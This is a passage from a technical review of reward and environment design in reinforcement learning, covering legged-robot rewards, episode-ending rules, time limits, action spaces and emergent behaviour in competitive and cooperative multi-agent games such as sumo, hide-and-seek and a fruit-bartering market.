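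Besides the reward for arrival, the full reward includes penalties for torque, collisions, abrupt actions and sharp accelerations of the joints and feet. Early in training, the robot also gets a bonus for heading toward the target, which Rudin and colleagues remove once the robot earns half of the maximum arrival reward. Another penalty applies when the robot stands still far from the target. Without it, the robots waited and then sprinted at the last moment, because discounting makes later penalties for moving count for less.

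The reward also affected the gait. With velocity tracking, the robot learned to trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together, which keeps the speed of its body nearly constant. Designers usually have to add a reward for lifting the feet, since the robot otherwise takes many tiny steps. With the arrival reward, it took large steps without that extra reward and learned an asymmetric three-phase gait. But each training run produced a robot that walked in only one direction relative to its body and turned around to go another way. Policies trained with the arrival reward later worked on a real ANYmal, which jumped a 0.6-meter gap and climbed a 0.55-meter box.

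This difficulty with velocity tracking remains in current work. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, warn that velocity tracking can prevent a robot from learning to jump over gaps, and name sparser rewards for reaching a position as a promising alternative. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, loosened velocity tracking instead. They trained a four-legged robot to cross gaps, beams and high platforms, and intended the shape of the terrain to "implicitly induce complex skills". On these obstacles, the penalty for exceeding the commanded speed stops growing past a set margin, so the robot can build up speed for a jump with only a small, fixed penalty. The usual penalty applies on ordinary ground, so the reward depends on the terrain.

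Wang and colleagues also added a penalty for feet that strike or scrape the edges of obstacles. Robots that began training on easy and difficult terrain together struggled to learn a proper trot, so the experimenters started them on ordinary terrain for 1,500 rounds of training. Mixing easy and hard terrain was evidently not enough of a curriculum by itself, even though each kind of terrain had ten levels of difficulty and robots moved up as they succeeded.

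### Shorter rewards for current robots

According to Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, rewards for humanoid robots have often had more than 20 terms. They used fewer than 10 to train two humanoids to walk on flat and rough ground under random pushes. The shorter reward still describes a way of walking in some detail. Besides matching the commanded velocity, the robot has to lift its feet to a suitable height, keep them parallel and uncrossed, stay near a default pose, hold its torso upright and avoid abrupt actions. It also gets a bonus for every step it stays up, and the episode ends if any part other than the feet touches the ground. They also encourage a symmetric gait by changing the training data rather than the reward.

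Counting reward terms can therefore understate how much a designer has specified. *OmniRetarget* (2025) describes humanoids that learn to handle objects from a reward with only five terms. But these robots learn to track a reference motion, which specifies the behavior in far more detail than a longer reward would. Five terms are enough because the reference motions don't contain the errors that other designers correct with extra terms.

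Removing reward terms can also make a robot fall more often during training. *Gait in Eight* (2025) trained a four-legged robot to walk on real hardware. At the same target velocity, adding extra penalties to the tracking terms halved the number of falls during training.

Gadde, Dugar and colleagues (2025), in *No More Blind Spots*, trained a two-legged robot on blocks, ridges, stairs, hills and flat ground, and observed that varied terrain did more than reward tuning to produce steady, unaggressive behavior. When they left out the easier terrains, flat ground and hills, the robot's gait became too aggressive, even though those terrains made up only 10 percent of the training episodes. They give no measurements for this comparison. Their reward still penalizes the robot each time the front of a foot hits the terrain, because it tended to stumble without this penalty.

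In *LoComposition* (2026), Kordos, Franz and colleagues provide better evidence on removing reward terms. They trained a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, on generated stairs, slopes, platforms and rough ground. They removed the terms that describe a gait, such as how long each foot should stay in the air, leaving only a reward for following commanded velocities, with or without a penalty for energy use. They enforced limits on torque, joint speed and tilt through the rule for ending episodes. The table gives averages over 12 seeds. Cost of transport is the energy the robot uses on flat ground divided by its weight and the distance traveled.

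| Version | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward, with a gait term | 3.0 | 0.64 |
| Velocity only | 3.72 | 1.18 |
| Velocity and energy | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Velocity and energy, with added gait rules | 2.65 | 0.43 |

With only the velocity and energy terms in its reward, the robot reached about the same terrain level as with the conventional reward and used 56 percent less energy. Adding gait terms made both results worse. The comparison with the conventional reward is less strict than the others because the conventional version kept its own training settings. It failed to learn to walk when Kordos and colleagues gave it the larger action scale that the other versions used.

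The versions with and without an energy cost trained on the same terrain but learned different gaits. With only the velocity reward, the robot learned to bound, spending about a quarter of the time with no foot on the ground. With the energy cost added, it learned to trot. The gait therefore depended on one general energy term, not just on the terrain and the velocity reward. The trot was also more reliable on the real robot. On a course with two platforms and a ramp, the trotting robot succeeded in four of five attempts and the bounding robot in none.

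Kordos and colleagues also ran something close to the test suggested by Simon's ant, where a walker trained on rubble moves to a smooth floor. The robot trained without an energy penalty lifted its feet high even on flat ground. The robot trained with the penalty lifted its feet 2.3 centimeters on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground. This adjustment depended on measurements of the terrain ahead. Without them, the robot reached a terrain level of only 1.4 and walked with one front leg stretched out to feel for obstacles.

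## Ablation studies: episode endings, starting states and action spaces

Kordos and colleagues could use a very short reward partly because their rule for ending episodes enforced the limits on torque, joint speed and tilt. Designers normally count that rule as part of the environment, but here it replaced several penalties. It is an example of hidden reward design, meaning a choice that looks like part of the environment but changes how policies rank, as a reward term would. Ablation studies, in which researchers change or remove one part of a training setup and train again, show that small details of an environment can determine whether a simulated body runs, stands still or throws itself to the ground.

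### How an ending rule turns a bonus into a penalty

Recall that adding a constant b to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if episodes never end. If a fall ends the episode, a policy that falls after n steps collects the constant only n times. Its return rises by

b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

which is less the sooner it falls.

In this example, each step before the episode ends earns a bonus b on top of any other reward. One policy runs, earning 2 per step plus the bonus, and falls after 50 steps, which ends the episode. Another stands still forever and earns only the bonus. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 50 steps count as about 39.5 and an endless series counts as 100, so running returns about 39.5 × (2 + b) and standing returns 100 × b.

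| Constant b | Running, then falling | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 0 |
| 1 | 118 | 100 |
| 5 | 276 | 500 |
| −3 | −39 | −300 |

Running is better than standing at b = 1 but worse at b = 5. The two tie at about b = 1.3, but with a discount of γ = 0.999 this threshold drops to about 0.1, so even a bonus of 1 would favor standing. In the last row both policies lose reward at every step, and a policy that falls immediately would beat them both.

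To find the hidden penalty for falling, we can subtract the bonus b from the reward at every step forever, including the steps after a fall. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, because they all lose the same amount. Running and standing agents then get their original rewards, while a fallen agent gets −b per step forever, which adds up to −b/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 with an ending rule is therefore equivalent to no bonus and a one-time penalty of 100 for falling, and a bonus of 5 is equivalent to a penalty of 500.

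If the body can run without falling, neither bonus makes standing the best policy, since endless running returns 300 with b = 1 and 700 with b = 5. But an agent falls often while it is learning to run.

### Survival bonuses and early falls

Reda and colleagues trained the two-legged walker in the PyBullet simulator with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They used the TD3 learning algorithm with ten random seeds for each setting, and scored every policy without the bonus so that the results were comparable. The default bonus of 1 did much better than the other two. With no bonus, the walkers got stuck falling forward, and with a bonus of 5, they balanced without ever taking a step.

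Standing was probably not the best policy even with the bonus of 5, because the same body learned to walk well with a bonus of 1. The larger bonus increased the reward lost in each fall while learning to walk, so training converged on standing.

Penalties can produce the opposite failure. Early in training, a humanoid robot may lose more reward through penalties than it earns, which has the same effect as a negative b. In *AGILE*, a workflow for training humanoids in the Isaac Lab simulator, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) call the resulting agents "suicidal". These agents learn to fall as soon as they can, so the average episode shrinks to almost nothing. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) adds a survival bonus to prevent this, and *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots from human motion, uses one partly to keep the total reward positive.

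A designer can also penalize the ending itself, as *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) does when a robot ends up upside down. Zhao and colleagues consider a fixed penalty fragile because it has to be worse than continuing from every state in which an episode can end, and the value of continuing changes as the agent learns. Their rule first rescales the rewards to a standard size. When the robot falls, the rule adds the estimated value of continuing and then subtracts 5. With γ = 0.99, this shifts the value of falling by 500. Under this rule, adding a constant to every reward should no longer favor standing or falling, since the constant also enters the estimated value of continuing.

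Zhao and colleagues tested the rule on a humanoid that had to stand up from the floor, with five seeds per condition. It led to fewer failed episodes and much smaller differences between seeds than a hand-tuned penalty did. The drawback is that errors in the value estimate feed back into training.

Benchmarks also differ in the reward for the final step of a failed episode. In the versions that *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses, the two-legged HalfCheetah gets a penalty of 1, the four-legged Go1 gets nothing, and the four-legged Ant still gets its full survival bonus. These amounts are small compared with the future reward the agent loses by falling.

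### Endings as a substitute for penalties

*CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", deliberately uses episode endings to shape behavior. The further a legged robot exceeds a limit, the more likely it is to lose all its future reward. In practice, the algorithm multiplies the rewards by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of ending, so larger violations reduce the rewards more.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) applies this method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, and notes that the factor 1 − δ shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Suppose a violent movement gets a reward of 2 for progress on the task and a penalty of 3 for the power it uses, for a net reward of −1. If the movement also breaks a torque limit and δ is 0.5, the net reward for that step becomes −0.5, so breaking the limit halves the net penalty.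 If δ is 1, the power penalty disappears. The paper avoids this problem by making every term positive. It replaces the penalty on power P with a reward of exp(−P/μ), where μ is a constant. This reward is largest when the robot uses no power.

Endings also affect which experience the agent learns from. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements. It normally started each episode at a random moment in the recording and ended it when the torso or head touched the ground. The ablation removed each of these in turn. The scores are returns scaled from 0, the lowest possible, to 1, the highest, and all tests used a fixed start and no early ending.

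| Movement | Both | Fixed start in training | No early ending in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Without early endings, a character could fall over and still collect some reward by miming the movement on the ground. Early endings remove that reward, which makes them "another means of shaping the reward function", as the paper puts it. They also keep the network from using much of its capacity on characters struggling on the floor, which helps training without changing how policies rank. The scores cannot separate these two effects, and most of them come from a single training run. Walking needed neither early endings nor varied starting states.

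The exact definition of an ending rule also matters. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess and colleagues tried ending the humanoid's episode either when its head came within 0.9 meters of its feet or when its head came within 1.1 meters of the ground. A humanoid crawling at full stretch could survive under the first rule but not the second, although neither task's reward had a term for crawling.

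Rules for ending episodes can have loopholes. In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) ended episodes when a character's trunk touched the ground for an extended period. One of their simulated dogs moved with an unnatural jitter that worked surprisingly well on bumpy ground. Peng and van de Panne suspect the jitter kept the trunk's contact with the ground too brief to count as a fall.

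A strict ending rule may also deprive an agent of practice in recovering. *REACH* (2026) trained a humanoid to switch between squatting and crawling. In simulation, the humanoid succeeded in all 25 attempts in one direction and 24 of 25 in the other. After training with a stricter ending rule and weaker random variation, it succeeded in only 15 and 17, respectively. The experiment changed both at once, so the ending rule's share of the decline is unknown.

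### Time limits mistaken for real endings

Most training episodes also end after a fixed number of steps. Designers usually set this limit so that the agent restarts often and sees more varied situations. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed the problems that arise when the learning algorithm treats a timeout like a fall.

Many algorithms learn an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state s. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, they move the estimate for s toward

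r + γV(s′), or toward r alone if the episode has ended.

Bootstrapping means using V(s′) in place of rewards the agent has not yet seen. With γ = 0.99, a walker that earns 3 per step and never falls has a discounted return of 300. If the algorithm counts the time limit as an ending, the target for the last step is only 3. The walker doesn't observe the time, so the same posture has a target of 300 in the middle of an episode and 3 at the end, and the value estimate settles between the two.

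If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should observe how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with two states. Jumping from the first to the second gives a reward of 1, but every later step in the second gives a reward of −1, so the best policy is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't learn this policy. When they let a simulated one-legged hopper observe the remaining time, it learned to hop efficiently and then dive forward just before time ran out.

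If the time limit is only a convenience, the algorithm should keep bootstrapping when time runs out. With this change, a hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. It had the same body and reward as the diving hopper. A third hopper, with neither a clock nor discounting, learned to stay in place and collect its survival bonus.

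A small grid without physics gives a similar result. Reaching one corner gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move subtracts 1, and episodes last three steps. The agent with a clock goes to the nearest corner if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. The agent that bootstraps goes to the 50-point corner from anywhere. The standard agent always heads for the nearest corner, even when it has too little time to arrive.

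Reda and colleagues found that bootstrapping at the time limit also helped TD3, especially with Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often than the other bodies. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) also bootstraps when an episode ends at the edge of the usable terrain, because the robot has not failed.

### Starting states

In their experiment on starting positions, Reda and colleagues also tested spreads wider than 30 percent of each joint's range. Walkers trained on narrow starts earned a return of 2,459 from narrow starts and much less from wider ones.

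| Share of joint range in the test | Trained on the same spread | Trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| 50% | 1,793 | 199 |
| 70% | 1,256 | 61 |
| 100% | 585 | 10 |

Training from a wider range of starting states made the walkers more robust, but slowed learning and lowered the final return. The benefit depended on the body. When tested from the full range of starting states, Ant had a return of 3,139 after training on that same range and 1,647 after training on a narrow one. HalfCheetah did slightly better after narrow training, with a return of 2,118 against 2,002. Reda and colleagues suggest that these two bodies are stable once they drop to the ground, so they quickly reach similar postures from very different starts.

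In principle, the choice of starting states doesn't change which policy is best, because an MDP has a policy that is optimal from every state. But when episodes start from a narrow set of states, many policies tie for the highest return. A policy's behavior in states it never reaches doesn't affect its return, so training provides no signal for improving that behavior.

Starting states can also give the agent information about the desired behavior. A backflip is hard to discover from a standing start, because a jump without a good landing earns less than no jump. In *DeepMimic*, some episodes began in midair, in poses taken from a recording of a backflip, so the character could learn to land before it could take off. With a fixed start, the character never learned to flip and instead made a small backward hop and stayed upright. Its score dropped only from 0.791 to 0.730, so the returns alone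 would not have revealed the failure. *DeepMimic* describes the varied starts as another way, besides the reward, for the agent to get information from the recording.

Temporary help can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues held a humanoid up with simulated forces, like a harness, and faded them out over the first 2,000 rounds of training. With the harness, training got past the early phase of negative rewards faster and reached a higher final reward. The forces were gone by the end, so they can't have changed the best policy for the final task.

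### Torques, joint targets and control frequency

The walker's actions are torques, but most current robots learn to output target angles for their joints. A controller then computes each torque as

torque = k₁ × (target angle − current angle) − k₂ × angular velocity,

so the joint behaves like a damped spring. The constants k₁ and k₂, called gains, set how stiff and how damped it is.

Peng and van de Panne compared torques, target angles, target velocities and simulated muscles as action spaces for imitating a gait. For a running biped with seven body parts, the choice made almost no difference, with target angles scoring 0.906 out of 1 and torques 0.903. For a running raptor with 19 parts, target angles scored 0.955 and torques 0.614. For a bounding dog, the scores were 0.980 and 0.802. Learning was also fastest with target angles on five of the seven movements.

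Reda and colleagues found target angles less useful. In their tasks, which had no movement to imitate, agents using target angles often learned faster at first than agents using torques, but sometimes ended with lower returns. With target angles, an agent can stand by outputting the same numbers at every step, because the controller corrects small disturbances. Standing earns the survival bonus, so agents often got stuck standing still during training. The two-legged walker had the most trouble, and learned to walk with target angles only after an initial phase of training with a wider range of starting states.

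The studies' results differ largely because the rest of their setups differed. Peng and van de Panne rewarded similarity to a moving reference, so standing still was a poor policy. Their agents observed the reference pose, which is a good first guess for the target angles, and started at random points along the movement. Reda and colleagues add that designers had tuned the standard walking tasks, including their rewards and starting states, for torque control. The learning algorithms also differed. Neither study supports a general ranking of action spaces.

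Target angles barely restrict what the body can do. Solving the controller's formula for the target gives

target angle = current angle + (torque + k₂ × angular velocity)/k₁,

so an agent that can choose any target and update it often enough can produce any torque it likes. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, use this conversion to prepare demonstrations for robots with different gains. They also trained agents by reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab across a wide range of gains. Every range led to successful policies, provided they retuned settings such as the scale of the actions. With soft gains and a reward that dropped sharply as the robot left its target pose, the robot learned to resist pushes stiffly. With stiff gains, a more tolerant reward and a penalty on abrupt changes of action, it learned to yield. The stiffness of the final behavior therefore depended mostly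 on the training incentives.

The assumption about frequent updates matters, though, because torque policies got worse faster than target-angle policies in Peng and van de Panne's experiments when the agent acted less often. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly summarizes later work as showing that torque control can earn more reward in the long run but needs a higher control rate to match target-angle control.

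Reda and colleagues varied the control rate by making the agent repeat each action for a set number of simulator steps. The two-legged walker and the hopper did best with a new action at every step, Ant with one every two steps, and the humanoid with one every three or four. More frequent control can't make the best possible policy worse, because an agent can always repeat its last action, so slower control must have helped the humanoid learn. Slower control also lengthens the agent's horizon. If γ stays at 0.99 per decision, an agent that acts every fourth step takes account of rewards about four times as far ahead.

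Torque limits set how strong the body is. Reda and colleagues report experiments by Abdolhosseini that multiplied the standard limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Agents with stronger bodies achieved higher returns, and below a certain strength they failed to walk. But high limits tend to produce unnatural movement, so Reda and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering the limits once the agent has found a good gait.

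### Which choices change the best policy

The table sorts these choices by whether they can change the best policy and whether they affect how easily training finds a good one.

| Choice | Changes the best policy | Changes what learning finds |
|---|---|---|
| A time limit that is part of the task, with a clock | Yes, as in the hopper's final dive | Not its main effect |
| Ending episodes at a fall, with a survival bonus | Yes, if moving carries a risk of falling | Yes |
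| Torque limits and control frequency | Yes, by changing which movements are possible | Yes |
| Starting states | No, in principle | Yes |
| Target angles or torques, and controller gains | Hardly, if the agent acts often enough | Yes |
| A temporary harness | No | Yes |

Reward terms also differ in whether they change the best policy. Potential-based shaping does not, but the walker's torque penalty may. Whether a choice belongs to the environment or to the reward is therefore a poor guide to whether it will change the best policy.

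The ending rule can also outweigh explicit reward terms. DeepMind's humanoid got a bonus of 0.02 per step for not falling. A fall ends the episode, so with γ = 0.99 the humanoid loses about 2 in future bonuses. If it was walking steadily at 1 meter per second, it also loses about 100 in future rewards for speed.

Changing the terrain can change the effect of the survival bonus, even when the reward and the ending rule stay fixed. The runner in the earlier example earns 2 per step, plus a bonus of 5, but would earn less overall if it risked falling at each step. On smooth ground, with a risk of 0.1 percent, running returns about 637 and standing returns 500. On rough ground, with a risk of 1 percent, running returns about 352, so standing becomes the better policy. A designer who makes the ground rougher to encourage more skillful movement may therefore have to lower the bonus as well.

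## Experiments with competing and cooperating agents

Other learning agents can make an environment harder without further work from the designer, whereas to get harder terrain the designer has to build it or write a program that does. When one of two wrestling agents learns to push, the other needs a steadier stance, even though the rules and the reward haven't changed. Researchers have used this effect to train agents that wrestle, build shelters, trade fruit and play a team video game.

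### How learners change each other's problem

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explained the idea in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns the task into ordinary Go, which gives the player much more to learn.

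Mathematically, the opponent is part of the agent's environment. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s while an opponent with policy π₂ takes action b. For the agent, the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r is

p(s′, r | s, a) = Σ π₂(b | s) × P(s′, r | s, a, b),

where P stands for the rules of the game and the sum runs over the opponent's possible actions. The rules stay fixed, but π₂ changes whenever the opponent learns. The agent then faces a different p, and its best policy may be different too.

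Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum, because the learners produce it themselves. They argue that it also helps agents explore. An agent that always does what currently seems best will still try new things if its opponents keep defeating its old strategies.

An autocurriculum can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent always plays rock, its opponent is rewarded for learning paper, then the agent is rewarded for learning scissors, and so on. A common remedy is to train against old versions of the opponent as well as the newest. If the old versions played rock, paper and scissors equally often, every move scores zero on average against them, so the agent gains nothing by switching.

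### Wrestlers and kickers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested whether competition could produce physical skills in simple surroundings. They used simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" in four games: sumo, in which an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring; a race between two agents that start face to face; a game in which one agent tries to block the other's way; and a penalty shootout.

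The winner usually gets 1,000 and the loser −1,000. In sumo, both agents get −1,000 for a draw, which encourages them to attack. Suppose the opponent is standing still, and an attack wins with probability p and otherwise loses. Attacking then earns 2,000p − 1,000 on average, which is better than a draw for any p above zero. If a draw earned zero, attacking would be better only for p above one half. The goalkeeper gets an extra 500 for touching the ball in a successful defense and another 500 for still being on its feet, because Bansal and colleagues found that these bonuses made its defending look more realistic.

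An untrained humanoid can't stand up, so it has almost no chance of scoring a goal by accident. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with an exploration reward for basics such as standing and moving toward the goal, and faded it out:

reward = α × (exploration reward) + (1 − α) × (result of the game, on the last step only).

The weight α fell from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 for the shootout. This phase usually took 10 to 15 percent of training, and the agents could not learn without it.

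The agents learned several skills that neither reward describes. Humanoid wrestlers took a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Blockers raised their arms and runners ducked under them. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper. Different random seeds often led to somewhat different behavior.

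Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the exploration reward throughout, and these clearly lost to agents whose exploration reward was phased out. In sumo they learned only to stand and move toward the center of the ring, which earned the exploration reward directly. The kicker carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it. The games were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the reward schedule. Competition led to the more interesting skills only when agents first received a denser reward that was later removed.

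Other sumo experiments have used extra reward terms. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) rewards wrestlers early in training for staying near the center, approaching the opponent and exerting force on it. *CompetEvo* (2024), in which the competitors' limbs can change length and thickness, gives similar rewards for position and movement, and a reward of 2,000 for a win.

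The choice of opponents also mattered. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents against four selections of past opponents and then had the agents fight each other. The table gives each agent's average win rate in percent. Many matches ended in draws.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25 | 34 |
| Versions from the last fifth of training | 40 | 36 |
| Versions from the last half | 63 | 36 |
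| Versions from the whole of training | 35 | 50 |

Training against only the latest opponent was worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best way to select opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a useful opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and gives its opponent no practice.

Variation in the rest of the environment helped only in the right amount. Kickers failed to learn when the ball and the players started the shootout in widely varying positions, but if the positions were always the same, they learned a shot that worked only from there. Starting with little variation and gradually adding more solved both problems.

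Some of the skill carried over to a task with no opponent. In a simulated wind, a sumo agent stayed upright for an average of 372 of a possible 500 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained alone to walk. In the strongest wind, the figures were 123 and 95. The two agents had also trained with different rewards, so competition may not account for the whole gap.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40 percent of each episode, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward for hiding or seeking.

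After that, each hider got +1 on every step when the whole team was out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Agents also got −10 for going too far outside an 18-meter square, which equals the difference in reward between five steps hidden and five steps seen. No reward term was based on boxes, ramps or locks.

The strategies appeared in this order, averaged over three training runs:

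| New strategy | Team | Approximate episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early training |
| Building a fort from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into the fort with a ramp | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the area | Hiders | 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

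To surf, a seeker climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box, grabbed it and moved while standing on it, so the box moved too. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence of strategies to end when the hiders locked the ramps.

In the default setup, the agents needed 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training on a large distributed system, to reach the ramp-locking stage. The results also depended on settings outside the game. The default batch size was 64,000 short pieces of experience, and runs with batches of 16,000 or fewer never converged. During training, the network that predicts future reward received the full state of the world. When it received only what the agent could see, the hiders did not learn to lock the ramps with the same amount of computing.

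These runs show that a very short reward function can lead to tool use. They are weaker evidence that the opponents' learning was essential, because the reported ablations did not include training hiders against seekers that had stopped learning.

### How the construction of the world shaped the strategies

Baker and colleagues did vary the world itself. They removed sources of random variation and counted how many of the six stages appeared. Four of their conditions form a factorial experiment in which only the walls and the size of the teams differ:

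| | Teams of one to three | One against one |
|---|---|---|
| **Random walls and rooms** | 6 stages | 6 stages |
| **No walls** | 4 stages | 2 stages |

Team size made a large difference without walls but none with them, so these two features of the environment interact. Hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields when there were no walls and one agent on each side. The reward was the same in all four conditions.

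Several strategies also depended on how objects worked. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it, so seekers could not use a ramp that a hider had locked. Giving each agent rather than each team its own lock could greatly increase the training required. In a simpler version of the game, agents could lock boxes but not ramps, and the hiders learned to drag the ramp into their room and block the doors. Box surfing was possible only because agents could move themselves without touching the ground, which Baker and colleagues list among the design inaccuracies that agents exploited.

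Small changes in layout could have large effects. In one variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food while the whole team was hidden, and each piece of food reappeared somewhere in a central square after they ate it. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after 15 billion steps of experience. When the sides were a fifth as long, this took 45 billion steps. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

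A more thorough change to the reward led the agents to use the same boxes differently. In a food-protection game, seekers earned 3 for each piece of food they collected and hiders lost 3. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and boxed them in, rather than walling off the food as Baker and colleagues had expected. The game also penalized hiders for going near the outer walls after that phase. They learned the strategy in half the time without this penalty and took twice as long when it applied from the start, but the strategy itself hardly changed.

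### Comparison with curiosity, and tests on new tasks

Agents can also learn to handle objects through intrinsic motivation, in which an exploration bonus is the only reward. Baker and colleagues tried a bonus of 0.1/√N for a situation counted N times so far. When the counts covered only the positions of boxes, a single agent moved around and shifted boxes a good deal. Agents moved boxes far less when the counts covered everything they could observe. A more advanced novelty reward did only slightly better.

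A designer using novelty counts had to decide in advance which features were interesting. Hide-and-seek did not require this decision, but its designers had chosen a game in which boxes and ramps were useful. The comparison between the two methods also used how far things moved as a rough measure of skill.

Training in hide-and-seek gave agents a modest advantage on other tasks. Baker and colleagues trained three groups on five new tasks: agents already trained in hide-and-seek, agents already trained with a count-based novelty reward, and untrained agents. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both other groups at locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at remembering how many boxes had disappeared behind each wall.

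On the remaining task, building a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had built forts in hide-and-seek learned slightly more slowly than untrained agents and reached the same final reward. On both construction tasks, policies from the running-and-chasing stage transferred about as well as later ones. Baker and colleagues suspect that the fort-building skill was too entangled with the rest of the policy for further training to reuse it. They also doubt that the game as built can produce more than six stages. XLand was later designed to avoid this limit by generating many multiplayer games.

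### When agents learn to barter

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that putting many capable agents in one world is not enough to drive innovation, because an empty room offers nothing to invent, however many agents are in it. To find out which features of a world matter, they built Fruit Market, a grid of apple and banana trees, and trained a new population of 16 agents for each version of it.

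Ten agents play in each episode. Half are apple farmers, who always succeed in harvesting a ripe apple tree but succeed with a banana tree only 5 percent of the time per step. They get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for a banana. These numbers are reversed for the other half, the banana farmers. Walking slightly reduces an agent's reward, and an agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses 1 on every further step until it eats. To trade, an agent posts an offer such as one apple for two bananas, and the program swaps the fruit when two nearby agents have compatible offers.

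In the default world, the agents learned to grow what they were good at growing and trade it for what they preferred. Prices responded to scarcity. With equal numbers of trees, three apples bought three bananas, but when apple trees were twice as common, three apples bought only two bananas. Changing the reward had less effect. When Johanson and colleagues multiplied banana farmers' reward for apples by up to five, neither the price nor the production of apples rose, contrary to their predictions. Lower rewards reduced the price but not production. These results come from a single training run per setting.

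The hunger penalty turned out to be essential in the default world, even though trained agents ate often enough to avoid it almost entirely. Johanson and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of this penalty with a restriction on farming:

| | Agents can harvest both fruits | Agents can harvest only their specialty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunger penalty** | Trade appears quickly | Not tested |
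| **No hunger penalty** | Almost no trade | Trade appears more slowly |

Without the hunger penalty, apple farmers spent much of their time slowly harvesting bananas, and they ate fruit as soon as they had it. An agent with an empty inventory can't discover what an offer does. The penalty gave agents a reason to harvest the easy fruit and keep some in reserve, which left them with something to trade. Restricting each agent to its specialty also ensured that it had tradable fruit. Changing either the reward or the environment could therefore lead to trade, even though neither change was defined in terms of trading.

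The distribution of trees determined whether merchants appeared. On a map with walls, an apple region, a banana region and a neutral region, Johanson and colleagues reduced the number of trees in the neutral region and kept the rewards the same. Some agents there began to buy the fruit they could grow easily but that gave them little reward to eat, and to sell it elsewhere at a better price.

| Trees in the neutral region, compared with normal | Agents reselling fruit, out of eight |
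|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 7 |

One of the seven bought fewer than two apples per episode. Without walls, agents from the neutral region instead divided their time between the other two regions. Merchants also depended on other agents learning to trade first, because that trade created the price difference they profited from. This is a clear autocurriculum, but it depended on a shortage that the experimenters had arranged.

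Trade was fragile in other ways. When agents could only hand over fruit or drop it on the ground, they never learned to exchange it, because whoever received an apple could eat it without giving anything back. Trade failed in 4 of 14 versions of the world when the program accepted only exactly matching offers, and in 10 of 14 when agents had to assemble an offer one fruit at a time. Quadrupling the penalty for walking almost eliminated trade, but trade returned when the experimenters added a marketplace with fixed offers.

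The learning algorithm mattered just as much. Agents trained with A2C, a slightly older method than the one used in the main experiments, never learned to trade in the default world, and half of them never did better than an agent that stands still and starves.

### Capture the flag, with evolved rewards

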